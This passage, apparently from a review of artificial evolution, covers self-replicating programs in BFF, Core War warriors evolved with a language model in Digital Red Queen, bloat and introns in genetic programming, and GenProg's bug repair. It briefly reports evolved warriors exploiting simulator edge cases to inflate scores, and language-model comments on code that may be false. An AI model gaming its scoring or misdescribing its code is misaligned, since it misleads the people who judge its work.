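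In one test, researchers set a limit on copying, canceled any interaction that exceeded it, and restored both programs to their earlier state. Self-copying programs still appeared, only somewhat later, even when the limit was as low as two. The strictest limits prohibited copying altogether, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Copiers took far longer to arise under these limits, but 40 percent of runs had produced one after 50 million epochs. The limits did prevent copiers from taking over, because any copying that exceeded the limit was undone.

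Programs capable of taking over the soup were present, but the limits kept them from spreading. Because the soup stayed disordered, anyone who measured only compression would have thought the limits prevented copiers from arising. If the experimenter had then lifted the limits, any copier that existed at that moment could have begun to spread.

This revision does not change the main result of 2024, that self-replicators arise from random bytes with no score to guide them and often take over. The new figures also support the earlier argument that few copiers are present at the start. At one copier per 29 million random programs, only about one initial soup in 220 would contain any. Takeover still requires interaction, because programs that never meet cannot overwrite one another.

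Runs without random changes showed that interaction is enough to produce copiers, and it works better than untuned sampling. But neither interaction nor the gradual assembly of copied pieces is necessary, and the strong form of the claim that interaction is an especially good way to find copiers does not hold. Knierim and colleagues still think that exchanging genetic material is a powerful search method in biology, but they no longer consider BFF a good model of it.

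The two sets of results do not fully agree. If every program meets one partner per epoch, 2.5 million interactions in a soup of 131,072 programs take about 38 epochs. If each new copier then had the planted copier's 22 percent chance of success, most soups should be taken over within a few hundred epochs, yet only 40 percent were taken over within 16,000 epochs. Part of the difference probably comes from the programming language. The main dialect in the 2026 experiments has a copy instruction that also moves the reading head, which makes copying loops shorter. Copiers that arise by chance may also be much worse at spreading than a hand-written one. Knierim and colleagues report similar results in several dialects, but they measured how soon copiers emerged, not how likely each was to take over.

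### Languages in which copiers do not arise

The Google team also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different place if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, and people can write a self-replicator in it, but none arose in the experiments. The researchers suspected length was the reason, because the shortest copiers they could write in SUBLEQ were much longer than those in BFF. Each additional byte that must have one exact value makes a copier 256 times less likely to turn up in a uniform random sample. The failure shows that copiers are rare in SUBLEQ, but a longer experiment might still produce one.

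Some systems cannot support self-copying programs even though they are capable of universal computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) shows this for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update according to the same rule, based on their own states and those of their neighbors. John von Neumann's work in the 1940s had shown that such a grid can contain a pattern that computes and also builds copies of itself, which made it seem natural to assume that any grid capable of universal computation could support self-replication.

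Cotler and colleagues disproved this with a one-dimensional example in which small computing units called heads move along a line of cells, reading and rewriting them. A single head can carry out any computation, but it stops if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. Each head therefore works alone. It can write out a full description of itself, but it cannot make a second head or use an existing one to act on the description.

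The proof uses a minimal definition of self-replication, in which a pattern of limited size must go through at least two steps of activity and give rise to any number of copies that behave in the same way. No pattern in the example can do this. The researchers also proved that a stronger kind of universality is sufficient for self-replication. An automaton has this universality if it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, cell by cell.

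This distinction also applies to the copiers in BFF, Avida and Tierra. Cotler and colleagues point out that these programs copy only their own description, while the virtual machine supplies everything needed to carry it out. Their point is a more precise version of Tyler's objection to Amoeba. A BFF copier produces another copier only because the computer will later run any 64 bytes in the soup as a program.

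## Evolving programs that fight for memory in Core War

Core War is a programming game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984. Players write programs called warriors, which share one memory. The computer runs whatever instructions it finds there, so a warrior can crash an opponent by overwriting instructions the opponent is about to run.

Dewdney traced the idea for Core War to a story about two programs. Coding Horror's *Core War* reprints his description of the first, Creeper, which copied itself whenever it ran, spread through a company's network and crowded out useful work. In the story, the second program, Reaper, destroyed the copies.

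Most warriors are not digital organisms. Some copy themselves during a battle, but the game adds no random copying errors, so a warrior improves only if a person or an evolutionary program outside the game rewrites it between battles.

### How one warrior kills another

The memory, or core, is a ring of cells (typically 8,000), each containing one instruction in a language called Redcode. Instructions refer to other cells by their distance from the instruction's own cell, so a warrior works the same way wherever the simulator places it. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each. Unlike Tierra's organisms, they can write anywhere in memory.

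Each warrior starts with one process, a marker for the next instruction to execute. The instruction SPL adds another. A warrior's processes share its turns, so with ten processes each runs at a tenth of the speed. A process dies if it executes the instruction DAT, and a warrior loses when it has no processes left. Writing a DAT into an opponent's code does nothing until one of its processes executes it.

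A simple "bomber" needs only four instructions. The fourth is a DAT that contains a number. The first adds 4 to that number, the second copies the DAT to the cell that many places further on, and the third jumps back to the first. The copies land four cells apart, so the bomber needs 2,000 of them, or 6,000 steps, to go around the 8,000-cell core. Because 8,000 is a multiple of four, the last copy lands on the original DAT and does no damage. By then, the bomber has hit any opponent that has stayed in place and occupies at least four consecutive cells.

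Replicators copy their own code around the core and start a process in each copy. They are hard to kill, but they often draw because they fail to kill their opponents. Scanners search for an opponent's code before attacking it. Many first overwrite the code with SPL instructions, which make the opponent create useless processes until it has almost no time to run useful ones. They then kill it with DATs. Players compare the three strategies to rock, paper, scissors because scanners tend to beat replicators, replicators tend to beat bombers, and bombers tend to beat scanners, which are longer, more fragile and easily distracted by stray bombs.

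Human players also use a trick similar to that of Tierra's hyper-parasites. Warriors called vampires overwrite an opponent's code with jumps into their own code, which captures the opponent's processes instead of killing them.

### Evolved champions in small memories

Players have long used evolution to write warriors. According to corewar.info, a site about the game, David Hillis's program RedRace produced the first evolved warrior to win a tournament. Warriors also compete on "hills", rankings that stay open to new challengers.

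In *Evolving Assembly Programs*, Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero adapted MicroGP, a tool that generates programs for testing microprocessors, to evolve Core War warriors. In August 2004, their warrior White Noise became the first machine-made champion of the SAL Tiny Hill, which they call the hardest and most active public contest. It stayed in first place for nine months and beat more than 70 human-written challengers, even though anyone could read its source code. Their evolved warriors eventually won all four main Tiny Hills.

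An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Exploiting co-evolution and a modified island model* (2003), reports that evolving warriors against one another was essential early in the search but could misdirect it near the end. A warrior that beats its current rivals may have adapted only to their particular weaknesses.

These successes came under tight size limits. A commenter on frontpage, a site that copies discussions from the forum Hacker News, gives the maximum length as 20 instructions on the tiny hill and five on the nano hill. Another gives the nano core as 80 cells and its battles as 800 cycles. Redcode's instruction types and options make 7,168 combinations, and each instruction also contains two numbers, which can take as many values as the core has cells. The number of possible programs is therefore

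(7,168 × 80²)⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸

for five instructions in the nano core, but about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 100 instructions in a core of 8,000 cells. Full-size battles can also last 100 times as long, so an evolutionary program gets through far fewer of them in the same time.

In *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* (2006), Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero report that MicroGP independently evolved a warrior with the same structure as the reigning nano champion. MicroGP also produced a self-modifying warrior with a strategy they considered completely new.

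Restricting mutation to legal code also narrows the search. *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024) does this in CodeGuru Xtreme, a game based on Core War. Its evolutionary program stores each warrior as a tree and changes the branches according to a grammar of assembly language. The grammar ensures that the computer can read the result, but most legal programs are useless.

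### A language model in place of random mutation

In January 2026, researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI described a method that uses a language model to make the changes. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, named it after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting just to keep up with others that are also adapting. It works as follows:

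1. Start with one warrior, written by a person or a language model.
2. Evolve a second warrior that does as well as possible against the first.
3. Add the winner to the list of champions without changing the earlier ones.
4. Evolve a new warrior in battles against all the champions at once, add it to the list, and repeat.

Each repetition, or round, uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each kind instead of the best programs overall. Kumar and colleagues sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes each started and how many memory cells each used. The algorithm picks a warrior from the grid at random and gives it to the language model, along with a short Redcode manual and a request for changes that might improve the warrior. The simulator then runs the new version in 20 battles from random starting positions. The new version goes into the matching box in the grid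 if that box is empty or if it scores higher than the warrior already there.

A mediocre warrior with 1,000 processes can therefore survive alongside a much better one with two, and its descendants may later be better than both. When the researchers put every warrior in a single box, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025. Larger models did not do noticeably better in preliminary tests. GPT-4.1 mini received no battle results. Its advantage over random mutation is that it can make several changes that work together. In a core of 8,000 cells, an instruction can take about 4.6 × 10¹¹ forms. If an improvement needs two specific new instructions at once, random replacement has about one chance in 2 × 10²³ of producing both, even if it picks the right two places. A language model can write both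 in a single edit. Other researchers use language models in the same way to evolve other kinds of program.

The score rewards warriors for staying alive while others die. For a battle of N warriors that lasts T steps, the simulator gives out N points in equal amounts over time, and the warriors alive at each step share that step's points:

fitness of warrior i = sum over all steps of (N ÷ T) × (aᵢ ÷ number of warriors alive)

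Here aᵢ is 1 while warrior i is alive and 0 afterwards. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one dies after 20,000. The loser scores 20,000 × (2 ÷ 80,000) × ½ = 0.25. The winner scores the same 0.25 for that period plus 60,000 × (2 ÷ 80,000) = 1.5 for the rest, a total of 1.75. If both survive to the end, each scores 1.

The score doesn't depend on which warrior killed which, so in a battle with several champions, a warrior that only stays alive while the others destroy one another scores as well as one that kills them all.

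The researchers also had to patch the simulator because some warriors exploited its edge cases, for example by making numbers grow exponentially. Thearling and Ray had a similar problem with Tierra.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 attempts per opponent. A warrior beats another if it scores higher in a one-on-one battle.

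| Warriors | Share of the 294 beaten | Beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution, on average | 1.7% | |
| Eight written without evolution, together | 22.1% | |
| All the evolved specialists, together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | | 27.9% |

The 96.3 percent figure counts a human warrior as matched if any specialist beat or tied it. Each human warrior had a specialist evolved to defeat it, so this figure mostly shows that the search can solve a problem it trains on. The 27.9 percent figure is the better guide to how an evolved warrior does against new opponents.

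The comparison with unevolved programs also exaggerates what evolution added, because it sets eight attempts without evolution against 294,000 with it. Sampling 1,000 fresh programs for each opponent and keeping the best would show how much of the gain came from revising earlier programs and how much from trying more programs.

For the full method, the researchers started separate runs from 96 human-written warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. They define a warrior's generality as the share of these 317 that it beats or ties. On average, generality rose over the rounds, even though the method never used the 317 warriors for selection. One of the best published examples, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 80.1 percent of them and beat or tied 84.5 percent.

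Generality rose whether each new warrior faced only the latest champion or a longer history, but the length of the history affected how the champions fared against one another. The researchers counted cycles in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With a history of ten champions, there were 77 percent fewer cycles than with a history of one. (They call ten the full method, although their runs went on for more than ten rounds.)

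A warrior that faces only the latest champion can win with a strategy that an older champion would have defeated. The next warrior can then win by returning to the older champion's strategy. A longer history of opponents prevents this cycling because new warriors must also face old champions. Parasites prevented the same kind of cycling among their hosts in Zaman's Avida experiments.

### Similar results from different code

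Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's phenotype by its list of scores against the 317 human opponents. They describe its genotype by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Over the rounds, the phenotypes from the 96 runs grew more alike, while the genotypes stayed as far apart as before. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary, describes this as convergence of "function rather than implementation".

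The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Their fitted curve is logarithmic, so the runs converge only as much between rounds 8 and 16 as between rounds 1 and 2. On the Hacker News thread, one of the researchers wrote that the populations "consistently gravitated toward similar behavioral phenotypes", which is a stronger claim than the paper supports.

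Phenotypes also changed more slowly in later rounds of each run, but this is partly a result of the method. Adding a tenth champion to a list of nine opponents changes the list much less than adding a second champion to a list of one.

Calling the phenotype "behavior" can be misleading, because it records the results of battles rather than the tactics used. Two warriors that drew with all 317 opponents would score 1 every time and have identical phenotypes, even if one survived by copying itself around the core and the other by starting thousands of processes in one place. The paper's pictures of battles between evolved warriors show a variety of strategies. The genotype measure is also imperfect, because an embedding of source code can reflect names and comments, which the simulator ignores.

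Despite these weaknesses, the result matters for recognizing programs by their text. Schulte's neutral variants diverged from a common ancestor one edit at a time, but the warriors from separate Digital Red Queen runs came from different starting programs and reached similar results without their code becoming more alike. Someone with the champions of 95 runs would have no particular reason to expect to recognize the champion of the 96th by searching for similar text. Text is more useful within a single run, because each round's search starts from the earlier champions and may keep parts of their code.

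Warriors can also rewrite themselves while they run, so a listing shows only the starting code. A detector could instead track how many processes a program starts or which memory cells it overwrites. But because convergence is so weak, it would still miss many evolved warriors, and it would also flag human-written ones that fight the same way.

The nano core seems to be different. MicroGP reproduced the reigning champion's structure there, perhaps because only a few five-instruction programs are any good. In larger programs, many pieces of code can do the same job.

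### Survival through many processes

To find out what makes a good warrior, Kumar and colleagues averaged the scores in 1,920 of their MAP-Elites grids. The best warriors started many processes but used relatively few memory cells. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more of the core did better. The researchers caution that the average is only a rough guide, because each score depends on the opponents in that round.

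They explain the advantage by noting that an attacker must stop every process to kill a warrior. A warrior's processes take turns, with only one executing an instruction at each step, so at most one can die per step. The simulator allowed up to 8,000 processes per warrior, and a warrior with that many takes 8,000 steps to die even if an opponent replaces all its code with DATs. That is a tenth of the longest possible battle. If the attacker misses some code that creates new processes, the warrior may recover.

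The scoring formula rewards those extra steps, which probably accounts for some of the advantage. Adding processes also slows each one down, and scanners exploit this weakness with their SPL instructions. Some human tournaments limit the number of processes, and the grids suggest that a limit would shift the advantage to warriors that spread across memory.

Human players had already found that programs can succeed by being hard to kill. *What is Core War?*, a news page for players, reports that a warrior named Monster_Human_Grunt entered one hill in January 2006 and survived 2,289 challenges before another warrior pushed it off in 2023. It combined a bomber with imps, single instructions that keep copying themselves into the next memory cell and running the copy. Imps rarely kill other programs, but they can survive after the rest of a warrior is gone.

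### Judging a warrior by its source code

Measuring generality takes hundreds of simulated battles, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether they could predict it from the source code alone. They fitted a linear formula that estimates a warrior's generality from an embedding of its code. On warriors not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for 46 percent of the variation in generality (R² = 0.461). With a smaller embedding model, it did almost as well (R² = 0.442).

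This result is impressive for a system in which changing one instruction can reverse the outcome of a battle, but it is a weak basis for judging any particular program. Estimates made from the code this way still have a typical error √(1 − 0.461), or about 73 percent, as large as that from guessing the average every time.

The formula may not reflect how the code works, either. The researchers computed the embeddings from the raw source, and a name such as Spiral Bomber Optimized v22 may indicate how many times the language model had revised the program. Later warriors tend to be more general, so a version number could help predict generality without describing the instructions. Removing names and comments before computing the embeddings would test this.

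The comments are a problem for human readers too. Warriors from Digital Red Queen come with explanations that the language model wrote, and the researchers warn that these may not be factual. Selection does not correct false comments because the simulator ignores them, so a warrior scores the same whether the description of its bombing pattern is true or false. A comment that was once accurate can also become false when a later edit changes the code. The model reads the old comments when it makes the next edit, so a false one could influence how the program evolves. Evolved code from Tierra or Avida came without explanations, so it did not have this problem.

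### Checks and later work in 2026

Later work has mostly extended the method rather than tested it. *DEI* (2026) combines several language models, each of which evolves its own warriors and shares its champion with the others after each round. The models run asynchronously, so a slow one does not delay the rest. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that methods like Digital Red Queen look for the most robust solutions rather than every way to beat a given opponent. Digital Red Queen's champions are therefore a poor guide to the range of possible attacks.

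Players have also started using language models. The news page lists ModelWar, an arena where AI agents submit warriors and challenge one another, and a project in which Stefan Kammann developed warriors with the help of a language model.

It is still unclear whether Digital Red Queen's warriors are better than those from older evolutionary programs. On the Hacker News thread, a programmer who had evolved warriors as a student expected language models to do much better because they can change several instructions coherently. However, the programmer regretted that the researchers had not used the game's standard benchmarks. An anonymous commenter later ran what they called a "quick and dirty" check of the two published examples on one benchmark, Wilkies. Spiral Bomber Optimized v22 scored 85 and Ring Warrior Enhanced v9 scored 34, while an example from the older evolutionary program MEVO had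 a reported score of 93.

This was an informal test of two warriors, and the researchers had chosen Ring Warrior to show a mixture of strategies, not for its strength. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the language model produced stronger full-size warriors than random mutation can. The paper compares the method with the same model without evolution, but not with the same search using random mutation, which would settle the question.

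## Why genetic programming fills programs with code that does nothing

Short organisms in Tierra copied themselves faster than long ones, and Core War tournaments limit the length of a warrior. But in standard genetic programming, a program's score usually depends only on its answers, so extra code doesn't lower the score. Programs get longer, and keep growing after their scores stop improving. Genetic programmers call this bloat.

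In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), William Langdon kept evolving populations of 500 programs long after they had solved their task. The programs were trees built from the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR. The task was the 6-multiplexer, in which two of the six inputs determine which of the other four the program should output. In one typical run, generation 312 was the first in which every program had a perfect score. The trees kept growing, and about 5,000 generations later one reached the limit of a million nodes, where a node is a single operation, input or constant. A typical program from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which only 111 affected its output.

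### A branch multiplied by zero

The formula 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which equals x² + x + 1, has seven nodes. Suppose that crossover has added a branch to it:

(1 + ((x + 1) × x)) + ((x − x) × (3 + (x × x)))

The program now has 17 nodes and gives the same answers as before. At x = 2 the original formula gives 7, and the new branch adds 0 × 7, which is 0. If crossover replaces the 3 with 1,000, the branch adds 0 × 1,004, which is still 0. The same is true if crossover replaces the whole last bracket with a tree of 500 nodes, provided that the tree returns an ordinary number. The last bracket is an intron, because no edit inside it can change the score as long as it returns an ordinary number.

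The x − x that produces the zero is not protected in this way. If crossover turns it into x − 1, the program gives 7 + 1 × 7 = 14 at x = 2.

A crossover that picks one of the 17 nodes at random has a 29 percent chance of landing in the five-node intron. If the intron grows to 500 nodes, the chance rises to 500 in 512, or about 98 percent.

Langdon's programs had no multiplication, but they produced zeros in other ways, for example by applying AND to an input and its opposite. When a zero is fed into another AND, the output is zero whatever the other input is. He also found many larger branches that gave the same output on every test. An edit inside such a branch could make its output vary, but rarely did. In the 500 generations after generation 312, 99.6 percent of children differed from their parent only in code beneath one of these constant branches, and about 0.4 percent of those children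 lost the perfect score. Among the few children with changes elsewhere, about 40 percent lost it.

### Why longer programs win

The oldest explanation for bloat, which Langdon traces to Andrew Singleton, is that introns (code that does nothing) protect working code, because crossovers that might otherwise hit it land in the introns instead. Wilke and Adami observed the same selection for mutational robustness in Avida, but in genetic programming, programs become robust by adding introns.

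*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists several rival theories. One of them, removal bias, is based on the position of introns (code that does nothing), which tend to lie low in the program tree, where branches are small. A crossover that leaves the working code alone therefore usually removes a small branch. The branch that replaces it can be any size, so children that keep their parents' score tend to be longer than their parents.

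Langdon's multiplexer run lets us compare these two theories. It produced 6,695 children that scored worse than their two perfect parents. About 51 percent of these children were smaller than the parent that supplied their root (the node that gives the program's output), and 30 percent were larger. Harmful crossovers tended to remove more code than they added, as removal bias predicts. But 90 percent of those parents were already smaller than the population's average, and this difference was much larger than any size change caused by the crossover itself. Small parents had more broken children, as the protection theory predicts.

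Programs can keep growing even when few children fail. Each generation of 500 requires 1,000 tournaments of seven programs to choose parents, so a single bad program takes part in about 14 of them. Two thirds of the later generations contained at least one bad program. Bad programs tended to be small, so removing them was enough to keep the average size rising over thousands of generations.

Another theory is that programs grow because there are many more long programs than short ones. In the example above, the last bracket can hold any tree. If it uses only x and the four arithmetic operations, there are 4 possible trees with one operation, 32 with two, 320 with three and 3,584 with four. With any of them, the program computes x² + x + 1 exactly. A search that wandered among equally good programs would therefore spend most of its time among long ones. Langdon's trees fit this theory, since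 they were about as deep as random trees of the same size. However, in periods when every program had the same score, the average size fell as well as rose, so the abundance of long programs did not by itself produce steady growth under crossover.

Crossover can also cause growth without any introns. Take two programs of three nodes, such as x + 1 and x × x. Crossover cuts a random branch from the first and puts in a random branch from the second. In each program, one node in three is the root, which brings the whole tree with it, and the other two are tips. The possible children are:

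| Size of child | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 node | 2/9 |
| 3 nodes | 5/9 |
| 5 nodes | 2/9 |

The average is still three, so crossover alone has not made programs longer. But a single node can compute very little, and if selection discards the one-node children, the average size of the rest is 25 ÷ 7, or about 3.6. The crossover bias theory explains program growth this way. When Langdon compared the sizes of his evolved trees with those predicted for crossover without selection, they matched well at both extremes, but many more trees had similar sizes than predicted.

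*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites a 1994 study by Tackett, who found that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when selection ignored fitness. This rules out crossover as the sole cause, but it doesn't distinguish among the theories, because all of them rely on selection in some form. The mechanisms they propose can also operate together. Crossover bias is most plausible early in a run, when very short programs perform worse. It is less convincing once every program has a perfect score, and Langdon's data better support the protection theory at that stage.

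### Runs of up to a million generations

If growth depends on crossover occasionally breaking the working code, it should stop when programs become so large that this hardly ever happens. Suppose that N programs each have S nodes, of which C form the working core. Crossover then hits a core about N × C ÷ S times per generation. This falls below one when

S > N × C

In the multiplexer runs, each population had 500 programs and the core averaged 497 nodes, which gives a predicted limit of about 250,000 nodes. To test the prediction, Langdon ran ten populations of 50 programs for 100,000 generations without a size limit, expecting growth to level off near 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each run reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but the average tree at the end was never more than 6 percent of that size. The median of the ten runs' average sizes was 42,507 nodes. That is a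 reasonable match for such a rough formula, though only two of the ten populations solved the task, so the size of the core is unknown in most of them.

Programs evolve differently on tasks with numerical answers, because they can keep getting slightly closer to the target. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved approximations to x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², scored at 48 values of x. With populations of 4,000, all ten runs reached a program size limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000. Size grew roughly as a power of the number of generations, with exponents between 1.1 and 1.9. At an exponent of 1.2, doubling the number of generations multiplies the size by about 2.3. Each run also produced hundreds or thousands of tiny improvements.

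Populations of 48 did much worse. In one of them, from generation 19 until the run ended at generation 1,000,000, the best program returned 0.0769947 whatever the value of x. Earlier programs had come close to the right answer at more of the test points, but they died out because their average error was higher. Meanwhile, trees in the run grew as large as 64 million nodes.

Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, later evolved programs of more than two billion instructions, nested up to 20,000 levels deep, on the same task. They still saw improvements but concluded that depth was limiting them. Langdon (2025), in *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, used programs that are lists of instructions instead of trees and had them predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. These programs reached four million instructions in 100,000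 generations and typically improved hundreds of times in the later stages.

### Errors that fade before they reach the output

Most operations lose some information about their inputs, and multiplication by zero is an extreme case. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so an error that turns one into the other doesn't change the result. In a tree, an error near the bottom must pass through every operation between it and the root, and any of them may hide it.

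In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured how often an error inside an evolved program leaves its output unchanged. He evolved programs to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and let them grow for 1,000 generations. He then took one program tree from each of ten runs, which together had 487,186 nodes. For each node and each of the 20 tests, he replaced the node's value with a random integer while the program ran. The output did not change in 99.7 percent of these 9,743,720 cases.

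The share of errors that travelled d levels up the tree was roughly

exp(−d ÷ k), with k between 3 and 5

so each level hid between 18 and 28 percent of the errors that reached it. Between 4 and 14 percent of errors travel ten levels, and at most 2 percent travel twenty. Adding 1 to a value had almost the same effect as replacing it with a random number, because the operations that stopped the errors stopped small and large ones alike. Of the small errors that stopped at the same place in all 20 tests, a fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero. The others stopped at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers and returns a default value if no such answer exists. An index that is already out of range usually stays out of range after an error, so the function returns the same default.

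The 99.7 percent figure depends on bloat, because it counts every node equally and most nodes in these trees were far from the root. The share of nodes that could affect at least one test was 7.5 percent in the smallest tree, which had 771 nodes, and was lowest, at 0.03 percent, in a tree with 53,305 nodes.

The effect also appears without evolution. Langdon (2022), in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, generated random formulas of 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications, and found that changes deep inside them seldom altered the score, even with 1,501 tests. Selection for protection can't explain this, because the formulas had not undergone selection. One reason is rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1,000 + 0.00001 gives exactly 1,000, so a small change to the second number doesn't affect the result.

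Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, reports that long, evolved instruction lists also resist crossover and mutation, but that almost all their instructions move information between registers without losing any. The explanation that errors fade a little at every step therefore fits trees better than it fits these programs.

### Faults that tests do not expose

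A tester normally sees only a program's output, so a fault goes unnoticed if its effects fade before reaching the output. More tests of the same kind may not help much. In the Fibonacci programs, errors faded in nearly the same way on all 20 tests, which Langdon took as a sign that the tests were not independent.

The fault may still matter later. Suppose a branch of a Fibonacci program looks up item 25 of the sequence. During the 20 tests, the lookup always returns its default value because the program has not yet computed item 25, so an error in that item has no effect. Once somebody runs the program past item 25, the lookup succeeds and the branch can behave differently. The multiplexer programs do not have this problem. Their six inputs have only 64 combinations and the tests cover all of them, so code that did nothing in the tests will also do nothing in later runs.

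Langdon (2024) reports the same pattern in C and C++ programs written by people, where deeply nested code tends to tolerate more changes to its source. He thinks this helps explain why software companies prefer to test modules separately, and he recommends placing many checks throughout a program so that there is one close to wherever an error occurs. At the Fibonacci programs' rates, a check four levels above a fault would catch between 26 and 45 percent of errors, compared with less than 2 percent for a check of the output 20 levels up.

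Edits that don't change a program's score also slow evolution, because selection cannot favor them. In *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021), Langdon suggests building large systems from many small programs side by side, with most of the code within 10 to 100 levels of the point where its effects are measured. His illustration has 1,300 programs with an average height of about nine levels. This is still a proposal, and the illustration does not show that such a system would evolve well.

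### Keeping programs short

The simplest remedy is to limit program size. Without a limit, seven of Langdon and Banzhaf's eleven runs with 48 programs ended because the computer ran out of its 46 gigabytes of memory. Cartesian genetic programming has a built-in limit. According to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), it stores each program as a fixed-length list that describes a grid of operations and the connections between them. The fixed length stops growth, but parts of the list can still have no effect on the output.

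Parsimony pressure adds a penalty for length to the score:

adjusted error = error + c × number of nodes

With c = 0.01, the seven-node formula for x² + x + 1 scores 0.07 and the 17-node version scores 0.17, so selection now favors the short one. Choosing c is difficult. The constant 1 is a program of one node with an error of 11.0 on the original 21 test values. It beats the correct formula if 11 + c is less than 7c, which means c is greater than about 1.83. A much smaller penalty can also do harm where accuracy matters. The best of the ten large runs on x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² reached an average error of about one billionth. With a penalty of 0.0001 per node, any extra node that reduced the error by less than that would have made the score worse.

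Programs can also become too short to recover. If every program in a population is a single node, crossover can only swap one node for another, so the programs cannot grow again without mutation.

Algebraic simplification rewrites a program without changing what it computes. Three rules reduce the example from 17 nodes to seven: x − x becomes 0, zero times anything becomes 0, and adding 0 changes nothing. In Langdon's multiplexer program, replacing each constant branch with its value would remove about 99 percent of the code and leave a tree that a person could reasonably study. This replacement is safe because the tests cover every input. On other tasks, a branch that is constant in testing may vary on untested inputs, so only rules that hold for all inputs are safe.

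*Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an earlier finding that removing introns in every generation significantly reduced the performance of genetic programming. Simplifying only the final program avoids this loss of performance, but the dead code stays in the programs throughout the run.

The computer can avoid much of the computation that bloat requires without removing any code. If an edit's effect disappears partway up the tree, the computer can stop evaluating there and give the child its parent's score. In the Fibonacci runs, this reduced the number of operations evaluated by a factor of 27 to 41. However, the finished program is just as hard to read.

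Researchers are still trying to keep evolved programs compact. At the EvoStar conference in April 2026, Lachlan Stewart presented work on SLIM, a method for evolving formulas that fit data. SLIM belongs to a family of methods that build each child by adding to complete parents, so programs grow in every generation unless something removes code. SLIM can delete earlier additions as well as make new ones, and Stewart's work aimed to make it learn better and produce more compact formulas.

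### Can dead code become useful?

One objection to removing introns is that evolution may use them later. An edit could connect a dormant branch to the output, as changing x − x to x − 1 does in the example. *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (2019) warns that removing introns early can be harmful because they may be critically important to the process.

The drop in performance after pruning is only weak evidence that introns serve as raw material for evolution, because the usual explanation is that pruning exposes working code to crossover. Replacing each intron with meaningless filler of the same size could help separate the two explanations. The filler would absorb crossovers just as well, so any remaining loss of performance would suggest that the original code had some value as material.

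Dead code could not improve a score in Langdon's multiplexer runs, because the programs were already perfect. In one of the polynomial runs, a tree of about 13 million nodes scored better than all its predecessors in generation 752,071, and its descendants took over the population within four generations. Very large programs can therefore still improve, but this result doesn't show whether the improvement used code that had been dormant.

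Lenski's experiment in Avida gives a better hint. In the traced lineage, EQU required 35 instructions, and at least nine of them were in place before the function appeared. The first program to perform EQU didn't need those nine for copying or for any simpler function. Some of them may have been working until shortly before, since the lineage lost the NAND and AND functions in its last two steps. Knockouts of the final program cannot distinguish such instructions from ones that had never done anything.

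## Evolved repairs and code evolved with language models

Langdon's programs began as random trees. Engineers can also start from a human-written program and let evolution change a small part of it. GenProg does this to fix bugs. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine do it to improve programs, using a language model to write the changes. All three produce source code in ordinary programming languages and use a test score to decide which versions to keep.

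### How GenProg searches for a repair

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that takes the source code of a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others pass and represent behavior the program should keep. GenProg searches for a patch (a set of changes to the code) that makes the program pass every test.

The number of possible patches is enormous, so GenProg restricts the search. It edits only whole statements, such as an assignment or a loop. It inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, because a program that mishandles a situation in one place often handles a similar one correctly in another. It also edits only statements that run during the failing test. Statements that run only in that test have a weight of 1. Those that also run in a passing test typically have a weight of 0.01, which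 makes GenProg 100 times less likely to change them.

In each generation, GenProg discards variants that do not compile or that fail every test, and picks parents from the rest, favoring those that pass more tests. Mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another. Crossover exchanges the later edits of two variants. Once a variant passes every test, GenProg removes the changes that the repair does not need.

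The researchers illustrate this with a web server called nullhttpd. When a visitor sent data, the server used the length the visitor gave without checking it. An attacker could give a negative number, overflow the memory the server had set aside, and take control of it. In a simplified listing of the code, an ordinary page request runs lines 1 to 12 and line 18, while the attack runs lines 1 to 11 and 13 to 18. GenProg therefore concentrated on lines 13 to 17, which only the attack runs. Another part of the server already checked the length before using it, and GenProg eventually copied that check into the right place.

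The ordinary page request matters as much as the attack, because a server that refuses every request would survive the attack but fail the page request.

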